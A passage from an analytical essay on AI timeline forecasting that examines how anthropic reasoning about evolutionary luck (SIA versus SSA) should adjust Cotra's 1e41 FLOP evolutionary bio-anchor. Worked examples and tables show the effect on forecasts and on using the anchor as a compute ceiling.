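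If she wants to change only the length of the upper tail, she can join two half-normal distributions at 1e41, each with half of the probability, and use a standard deviation of 5 OOM below that point and 7 above it. The median stays at 1e41 and the chance of a requirement below 1e31 stays at 2.3%, while the chance of one above 1e51 rises to 7.7% (own calculation). This suits someone who can't rule out a lot of luck but thinks the rest of her uncertainty is already balanced around 1e41.

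### A procedure for choosing *L*

Working through the problem in a fixed order helps, because most of the luck people mention doesn't affect the anchor.

1. **Remove luck that programmers do not have to repeat.** This means luck before the first neurons and luck outside the brain.
2. **List the kinds of luck that remain, and give each a probability.** "No luck" should be on the list. The timing evidence leaves room for about one hard step in brain evolution, or possibly two, and it cannot exclude a one-chance step. A forecaster who is undecided between SIA and SSA should make a separate list for each.
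3. **Convert each kind of luck into computation.** A single hard step counts in full. A one-chance step counts in full only if failure is impossible to recognise until the end of a run. Luck between apes and humans adds little until it passes about 4 OOM, because that stretch is cheap to rerun.
4. **Subtract any bad luck that was peculiar to Earth.** Known delays justify a few tenths of an OOM at most. Ordinary waste belongs in *S*.
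5. **Look at the whole range of values before choosing a shape.** If very large values form a separate group, or have no natural upper limit, they need their own branch.

The first step often makes the largest difference. The Conversation's *Evolution tells us we might be the only intelligent life* supposes that seven rare developments all had to happen: the origin of life, photosynthesis, complex cells, sexual reproduction, complex animals, skeletons and finally intelligence. If each has a 10% chance, intelligence appears on 1 planet in 10 million. At 1% each, that falls to 1 in 100 trillion. Converting all this luck with the 1/*p* rule would add 7 or 14 OOM to the anchor.

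But only intelligence is clearly part of the evolution of brains. It alone would add 1 OOM at a 10% chance and 2 OOMs at a 1% chance. Complex animals are a borderline case because they needed nerves, and including them would raise these figures to 2 and 4 OOMs (own calculation). The percentages are only illustrations, and *We Might Not Be So Strange* (Ball, 2025) describes newer research suggesting that such steps may be more likely than scientists used to think.

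### Three forecasters

Suppose three people start with the same distribution, centred on 1e41 FLOP with a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude, and read the same evidence. They disagree about how to reason from their own existence and about where Earth's luck was.

The first accepts SIA and leaves out simulations. Her *L* averages 0.43 OOM even if she uses the compute-heavy 1/*p* rule, so her median rises to about 3e41 FLOP and her spread hardly changes. She doesn't need to decide whether octopuses are good evidence, because SIA already makes extreme luck very unlikely. She could reasonably leave the anchor alone. If she took simulations seriously, SIA would no longer favour high values of *p* so strongly, and she would need to ask where the luck was, as the other two do.

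The second forecaster accepts SSA and thinks that the great luck came before neurons. She thinks we see no aliens because it is hard for life to start, or to evolve photosynthesis and complex cells. She takes the abilities of crows and octopuses as a sign that brains improve fairly readily once animals have neurons. She puts an 80% chance on brain evolution having needed no luck and spreads the other 20% evenly from 0 to 6 OOM. Her median rises to about 4e41 FLOP and her standard deviation to 5.2 OOM (own calculation). In practice, she agrees with the first forecaster, although she thinks that intelligent life is extremely rare.

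The third also accepts SSA but thinks that Earth may have been lucky in the design of the brain. Octopuses do not reassure her, because the wormlike ancestor they share with us may have had a brain that was unusually easy to extend, a possibility that Shulman leaves open. She divides her beliefs as follows:

- a 40% chance of no luck in brain design;
- a 40% chance of luck worth between 0 and 6 OOM, with every value equally likely;
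- a 20% chance of luck so extreme that the anchor is useless as a guide.

She does not choose a number for the last group. Under SSA, she cannot determine from the dates or the other animals whether a single step needed 20 OOM of luck or 200. The requirement would be out of reach either way, so only the probability of the branch matters.

The table compares the results (own calculation). It counts everything in the extreme branch as above 1e51 FLOP.

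| Forecaster | Median (FLOP) | Standard deviation (OOM) | Chance above 1e51 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 3e41 | 5.0 | 2.8% |
| SSA, luck before neurons | 4e41 | 5.2 | 3.7% |
| SSA, luck in brain design, without the extreme branch | 3e42 | 5.4 | 5.8% |
| SSA, luck in brain design, with the extreme branch | 1.5e44 | undefined | 25% |

The second and third forecasters use the same rule but end up much further apart than the first and second do. For someone who accepts SSA, the most important thing to settle is therefore where the luck occurred.

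The third forecaster's overall median depends heavily on the 20% chance she gives to the anchor failing. If she lowered it to 10% and kept the other two groups equal, the median would be 2.2 OOM above the original anchor instead of 3.2. At 40% it would be 6.7 OOM above, and at more than 50% it would lie inside the extreme branch, where she has no numbers (own calculation). She would give more information by reporting the two branches separately, as an 80% chance that the anchor works, with a median of 3e42 FLOP, and a 20% chance that it fails.

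Erdil belongs with the second or third forecaster. When a reader of his question argued that most observers like us live in simulations, he replied that the argument needs SIA or something similar, which he does not think anyone can justify. So whether he should correct the anchor depends on where the luck was, and he approached the problem that way himself.

### Counting the same thing twice

A forecaster who adjusts for luck will probably make other adjustments too, and some may overlap with the one for luck. Ahuja and Schmidt list the correction for luck alongside several other criticisms of the anchor, including Lin's argument about the size of the space of brain designs. Correcting for luck and correcting for the size of the space both raise the compute requirement, but they can account for the same difficulty. If good designs were extremely rare in a vast space, evolution was lucky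 to find one. A forecaster who adds 4 OOM for luck and another 4 for the size of the space may have counted one rare discovery twice. She can add the compute needed to simulate an environment separately, because it doesn't overlap with the correction for luck.

Waste is even easier to count twice, because forecasters can allow for it in the centre, the spread or the weight of the anchor. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, reduces the evolutionary anchor's weight from Cotra's 10% to 3%. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he does so because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. A forecaster who adopts his weight, keeps Cotra's left skew and also moves the centre down for waste has counted it three times.

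The extreme branch can also overlap with the separate 10% that Cotra sets aside for requirements above every anchor. The third forecaster should check how much of her own 20% that 10% already covers before adding it.

Recent progress in AI can cause a similar problem. The reader who brought up simulations also argued that an anchor based on evolution completely fails to explain the success of deep learning and so deserves no further attention. Erdil replied that the figure is only an upper bound, and that ten years of growth in training compute, totalling 6 or 7 OOM, are not strong evidence against a requirement of around 1e40 FLOP. A forecaster who agrees with the reader could give the anchor less weight, or lower *L* because workable algorithms for intelligence now look easier to find. If she does both, she should make each change smaller than she would have made it alone.

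## What the adjustment does to a forecast

Even a large correction for luck barely changes the date in Cotra's full forecast, because the evolutionary anchor has a small weight. The correction matters much more to anyone who uses 1e41 FLOP as a ceiling on the training compute required.

### The weights and the last 10%

Cotra gives each anchor a weight, which is her probability that the least computation needed to train transformative AI is about what that anchor predicts. Each anchor's median assumes 2020 algorithms.

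| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolutionary | 1e41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The three horizon anchors all assume a neural network roughly the size of a brain. They differ in how much experience the network needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it: up to 17 minutes for the short horizon, 12 days for the medium and 32 years for the long. (Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights of the short and long horizons.)

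The last 10% covers the possibility that none of the anchors would work. Cotra had no way to estimate how much computation would be needed in that case, so when she calculates dates, she assumes it would mean no transformative AI this century. She thinks 25% would also be defensible, but doesn't see how anyone could defend 50% or more.

The 10% in the last row may already allow for extreme luck. One reason she gives for why training might need more compute than the long-horizon anchor predicts is that a good model could exist while the training method nearly always gets stuck on bad ones. This is close to Hard Intelligence, so a forecaster who reads the 10% this way has already allowed for extreme luck. A forecaster who thinks it is missing, and who gives the evolutionary anchor a 20% chance of failing completely, as the third forecaster did, should move a fifth of that anchor's weight into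 the last row, which raises it from 10% to 12% (own calculation).

### A worked example

Suppose that 1e35 FLOP becomes affordable, which is a little more than the median for the medium horizon. If the evolutionary anchor is a bell curve centred on 41 with a standard deviation of 5 OOM, then 1e35 FLOP is 1.2 standard deviations below the centre, and the chance that it is enough is 11.5%. Raising the centre by 3 OOM cuts the chance to 3.6%. Because the anchor has a weight of 10%, the full forecast falls by a tenth of the difference:

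0.1 × (11.5 − 3.6) = 0.8 percentage points

The table gives the same calculation for the other beliefs about luck (own calculation).

| Belief about luck | Chance that 1e35 FLOP is enough, by this anchor | Change in the full forecast (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No luck | 11.5% | 0 |
| 10% chance of +1 OOM, 10% chance of −1 OOM | 11.6% | +0.01 |
| SIA, without simulations | 10.0% | −0.15 |
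| SSA, luck before neurons | 10.1% | −0.14 |
| SSA, luck in brain design, with the extreme branch | 6.4% | −0.5 |
| 3 OOM for certain | 3.6% | −0.8 |
| So much luck that the anchor is useless | 0% | −1.2 |

According to Epoch AI's summary, the probability in Cotra's full forecast rises from about 8% by 2030 to 47% by 2050, or roughly 2 points a year. At that pace, losing 0.8 points delays the forecast by about five months. The symmetric proposal brings the date forward by less than two days (own calculation).

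The forecast's median is hard to move because it lies within the medium-horizon anchor. The three anchors with lower compute requirements hold 35% of the weight, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%. About 90% of the evolutionary anchor's probability is already above the medium-horizon median, and moving that part higher does not change the overall median.

Luck has more effect on forecasts for the end of the century, when budgets come closer to the anchor. Cotra assumes that a dollar bought 1e17 FLOP in 2020 and that this figure will grow by 6 OOM. She also caps spending on a training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest country. If that country is the United States, with an economy of $21 trillion in 2020 that grows by 3% a year, the cap allows about 2e35 FLOP in 2100. She also expects better algorithms to lower the evolutionary requirement by 5 OOM by then, so this budget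 is equivalent to about 2e40 FLOP at 2020 efficiency. Allowing for 3 OOM of luck lowers the chance that this is enough from 45% to 23%, which would reduce her 78% forecast for 2100 by about 2 points (own calculation).

All these figures keep the weights fixed, but a forecaster who believes in extreme luck may want to change them. The neural-network anchors assume that ordinary training methods can find a good model. If workable brain designs are extremely rare, that assumption is also in doubt. If the third forecaster applied her 20% chance of failure to all six anchors instead of one, she would move 18 points into the last row, for a total of 28% (own calculation). That is slightly more than the highest figure Cotra called defensible. This would change the forecast far more than any adjustment to the evolutionary anchor alone, so it matters whether training methods do find good designs.

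### Using the anchor as a ceiling

Some people distrust the other five anchors and use only the evolutionary one, as an upper bound. This gives it a weight of 100%, so a shift of 3 OOM lowers the chance that 1e35 FLOP is enough by 7.9 percentage points instead of 0.8. The chance that 1e41 FLOP is enough falls from 50% to 27% (own calculation).

A ceiling is a claim about the worst case, so it depends on the part of the distribution that luck affects most. The ceiling rises to 1e44 FLOP with 3 OOM of luck and to 1e61 with 20 OOM. A forecaster who accepts SSA and sets no upper limit on luck has no ceiling.

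The requirement is 41 + *L* − *S*, so the original ceiling of 1e41 FLOP still holds if engineers' savings, *S*, are at least as large as *L*. The smallest of the three savings that Shulman and Bostrom considered, 5 OOM, would offset 3 OOM of luck. Only the largest, 25 OOM, would offset a single step that needed 20 OOM of luck.

Cotra gives three reasons for her 90% confidence that the evolutionary anchor or something cheaper would work:

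- Machine learning has already reproduced some abilities that animals evolved, with vastly less computation.
- Engineers could improve on natural selection by making the search less wasteful.
- A run of 1e41 FLOP would be almost 20 OOM beyond anything affordable in 2020. It would have room for a model more than 8 OOM larger than those of the time, and she doubts that even experts could be confident it would fail.

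Only the argument about improving on natural selection starts from evolution's total compute, so it is the only one that luck directly weakens. A forecaster who decided that Earth had been extremely lucky could drop that argument and still have some reason to think 1e41 FLOP would be enough. Her support for that ceiling would then come from evidence about machine learning rather than from the history of life.

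The ceiling's exact height matters less if computation keeps growing quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective, compares forecasts of effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms). Cotra expected it to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, whereas figures from Epoch AI imply 10.7. An extra three orders of magnitude takes 5.4 years to cover at the slower rate and 2.9 years at the faster one (own calculation). Neither rate can continue indefinitely, and if growth stopped between 1e41 and 1e44 FLOP, compute would pass the lower ceiling but never reach the higher one.

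### Evidence from machine learning

If workable algorithms were too rare for engineers to find, people would still have been here to watch AI research fail. The selection effect that hides luck in evolution therefore does not apply to machine learning. Whether a forecaster accepts SIA or SSA, the field's successes are ordinary evidence that engineers can find such algorithms.

Cotra used this kind of evidence in 2020. AlphaStar's training run took about 1e23 FLOP, and for this comparison she put the combined rate of our ancestors' brains at 3e24 FLOP/s. Training AlphaStar therefore took less compute than those brains performed in one second. She argued that if engineers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and resembled jellyfish.

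Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP. That is 5,000 times as much as AlphaStar took, but only 50 seconds of evolution at the anchor's rate of 1e25 FLOP/s (own calculation).

These systems can also now do much more than play games. METR, which tests AI systems, measures their progress by how long the tasks they can do would take a person. According to Astral Codex Ten, by February 2026 the best systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and some that take hours, and were close to doing tasks that take a full day. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes systems that often complete very large software engineering projects if the results are easy to check. It also predicts faster progress in 2026 than in 2025.

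How easily a task can be checked is relevant to luck, because whether a program passes its tests is a much clearer signal than whether an animal survives. Progress on easily checked tasks is therefore partly evidence that engineers can avoid evolution's waste. It is weaker evidence about tasks where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one, such as choosing which research to pursue.

Evolution took its whole run of 1e41 FLOP to produce an animal that writes software. Engineers produced a system that writes software with about 5e26 FLOP, which is 14 OOM less. In the formula for the requirement, the engineers' savings (*S*) must therefore exceed evolution's luck (*L*) by about 14 OOM for that ability. Evolution could have had no luck while engineers saved 14 OOM, or it could have had 6 OOM of luck while engineers saved 20. Both cases give the same compute requirement, which is all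 a forecaster needs, so luck in evolution remains relevant only for abilities that engineers have not yet reproduced.

Success in machine learning should also reduce the probability of the extreme branch. Suppose the third forecaster thinks the progress since 2020 was five times as likely if good designs can be found as if they are out of reach. Her probability for the extreme branch falls from 20% to about 5%, and her median for the evolutionary anchor drops from 1.5e44 to about 7e42 FLOP. If she thinks the progress was only twice as likely, the extreme branch falls to 11% (own calculation). Nobody has measured this factor, and it depends on how closely the abilities already achieved resemble the ones still missing.

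### Learning from human text

Language models learned from text written by people, whose brains are the product of an evolutionary search that may have been lucky. One commenter on Cotra's 2022 post *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* estimates that accumulated human text contains about 1e12 bits and compresses some 1e26 bits of sensory experience from everyone who has ever lived. A model trained on this text gets many of the results of human intelligence without repeating the search that produced it, so its abilities don't show that human intelligence was easy for evolution to find.

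This is a good objection to using language models as evidence that intelligence evolves easily. But a forecast estimates how much computation engineers will need, and engineers have the text. Human data is one of the savings in *S*, and it can reduce the requirement without reducing *L*. A forecaster can therefore believe that evolution was extremely lucky and still expect transformative AI to be affordable. The concern is that transformative AI may need something that text does not pass on.

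The supply of text could be one limit. Another commenter on the 2022 post cites an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of publicly available text, while Cotra's median model would need 22 trillion data points. Audio, video and private text would add to the available data, and developers can use more computation to make up for having less data.

The more worrying gap is the ability to learn quickly. Text records what people have learned, but not the mechanism that lets a brain learn from so few examples. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra equates to about 100 human lifetimes of reading. AlphaStar needed about 10,000 lifetimes of experience. The evolutionary anchor is based on the assumption that a transformative model must have some critical ability, and Cotra's example of that ability is also efficient learning.

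Systems that learn without human text are a better test of this, but the evidence from them is weaker. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* discusses EfficientZero, a program that worked out the rules of a video game in about two hours of play. Cotra disagrees with people who took this as proof that ordinary training can match the speed of human learning, because a person would need perhaps 15 to 60 seconds to see what was going on in the game. A commenter objects that this comparison is unfair, since an adult already has years of experience with objects that move and collide.

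In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo names data efficiency and learning on the job as the two limitations he finds most plausible. He wouldn't be surprised if progress on them so far had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level, though he also thinks human level could be just a few years away.

It is unclear how much of efficient learning came from evolution. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, while the commenter who estimated the size of human text puts a person's sensory experience over 32 years at around 1e15 bits. On this view, evolution supplied a short program and nearly everything else came from experience. But we can't infer from the genome's size how lucky evolution's search was, because even a short program can be hard to find. The chance of guessing a particular 100-bit string is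 about 1 in 1e30 (own calculation).

Engineers may not need to reproduce fast learning at the start. Cotra argued in 2022 that a system that automates most AI research would be enough to transform the world, because it would speed up all later development. Such a system could learn inefficiently, from large quantities of code. If she is right, the difficulty of reproducing a lucky step in the evolution of fast learning might delay later systems but not the first transformative one.

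### Cotra's own revision

In 2020, Cotra forecast transformative AI with a median of about 2050 and a 15% chance by 2036. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, she moved the median to about 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to 35%.

Automating AI research is a lower bar than her original one, which was automating almost everything a remote worker can do. The lower bar also made short horizons more plausible, since a coding model can be useful without learning from year-long tasks. She gave significant weight to a new possibility, that training would take only about as much computation as scaling a language model to the size of a brain. She noted that deep learning had kept improving with scale and that progress on some benchmarks had beaten forecasts.

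She also corrected her 2020 price of computation by a factor of nearly ten. This correction of about 1 OOM applies to all the anchors. In the worked example, ten times as much computation raises the chance from 11.5% to 15.9% on the evolutionary anchor alone, and the chances on the anchors that require less computation rise too (own calculation). An ordinary error in the price of hardware can therefore change the forecast more than 3 OOM of luck in evolution.

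Her revisions move probability toward the anchors that require the least compute, which leaves less for the evolutionary anchor. At the 3% weight that Hobbhahn prefers, a shift of 3 orders of magnitude would change the full forecast in the worked example by only 0.24 points (own calculation).

### Verdicts in 2026

Astral Codex Ten judges that Cotra was right about most of her framework, including the growth in spending, but that her headline date was about 20 years too late. Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which she expected to improve efficiency by about 30% a year, while the later estimate is 200%. Over six years, the difference compounds to 2.2 orders of magnitude on every anchor (own calculation).

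The retrospective also argues that the strange anchors did little harm because the highest and lowest cancel out. Dropping all but the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a medium horizon, hardly changes the result. The weights support this. If the anchors are ordered by compute, the midpoint of their total weight falls 50% of the way through the medium-horizon anchor. Without the lifetime and evolutionary anchors, it falls 42% of the way through (own calculation). The retrospective gives the evolutionary anchor as 1e45 FLOP, which is Erdil's figure, not Cotra's.

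A reply, *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, rejects this defence. Nematodes account for more than 90% of the evolutionary anchor, and the reply argues that the computation in individual worms has no connection to how humans evolved. It takes the inclusion of such a number in the report as a sign that the whole method for producing estimates had become disconnected from reality. It compares Cotra to an economist who forecasts GDP growth using one scenario in which Christ returns and another in which aliens share their technology, and argues that nobody would trust the rest of that forecast just because the two extremes cancelled out.

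The objection to counting the worms is strong if 1e41 FLOP is meant as a best guess, but weaker if it is meant as a ceiling, because counting irrelevant computation only makes a ceiling higher than it needs to be. Leaving out the worms would lower the anchor, while allowing for luck would raise it. The reply's broader objection is harder to answer, since averaging several estimates helps only if at least some of them are close to the truth.

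It also points out that training computation no longer explains progress as well as it did, because recent systems do better partly by using more computation while answering a question. The reply estimates that GPT-5 used no more than about 1 OOM more training computation than GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had increased it by about 2. An anchor for training computation leaves out the computation used in answering, even when it is corrected for luck.

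### Whether current models still use the anchor

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, two later models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, determine the training requirement in the same way as Cotra's report, then add the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research. With updated data, Davidson's model predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can) in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and GATE predicts it in 2034. In both models, the weight on the evolutionary anchor would limit how much a correction for luck could change the forecast.

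The AI Futures Project no longer uses the brain as a reference point. It argues that trends in AI capabilities are now better evidence of the computation required than any comparison with biology. Its model extends the trend in METR's measurements of task length to the point where AI could do all of a company's coding, and estimates how much effective compute that would take. The group's revision, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026), describes the original model in the same terms and reports slightly shorter timelines.

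A forecast that extends a benchmark trend has no evolutionary anchor to widen, but it depends on the trend continuing into abilities nobody has yet measured. The AI Futures Project thinks it reasonable to extend the trend for at least the next few years, but accepts that such trends sometimes break. A forecaster who thinks the design of the human brain took great luck can allow for that by raising the probability that the trend stalls before AI can do research on its own. She can then revise that probability as new systems appear.
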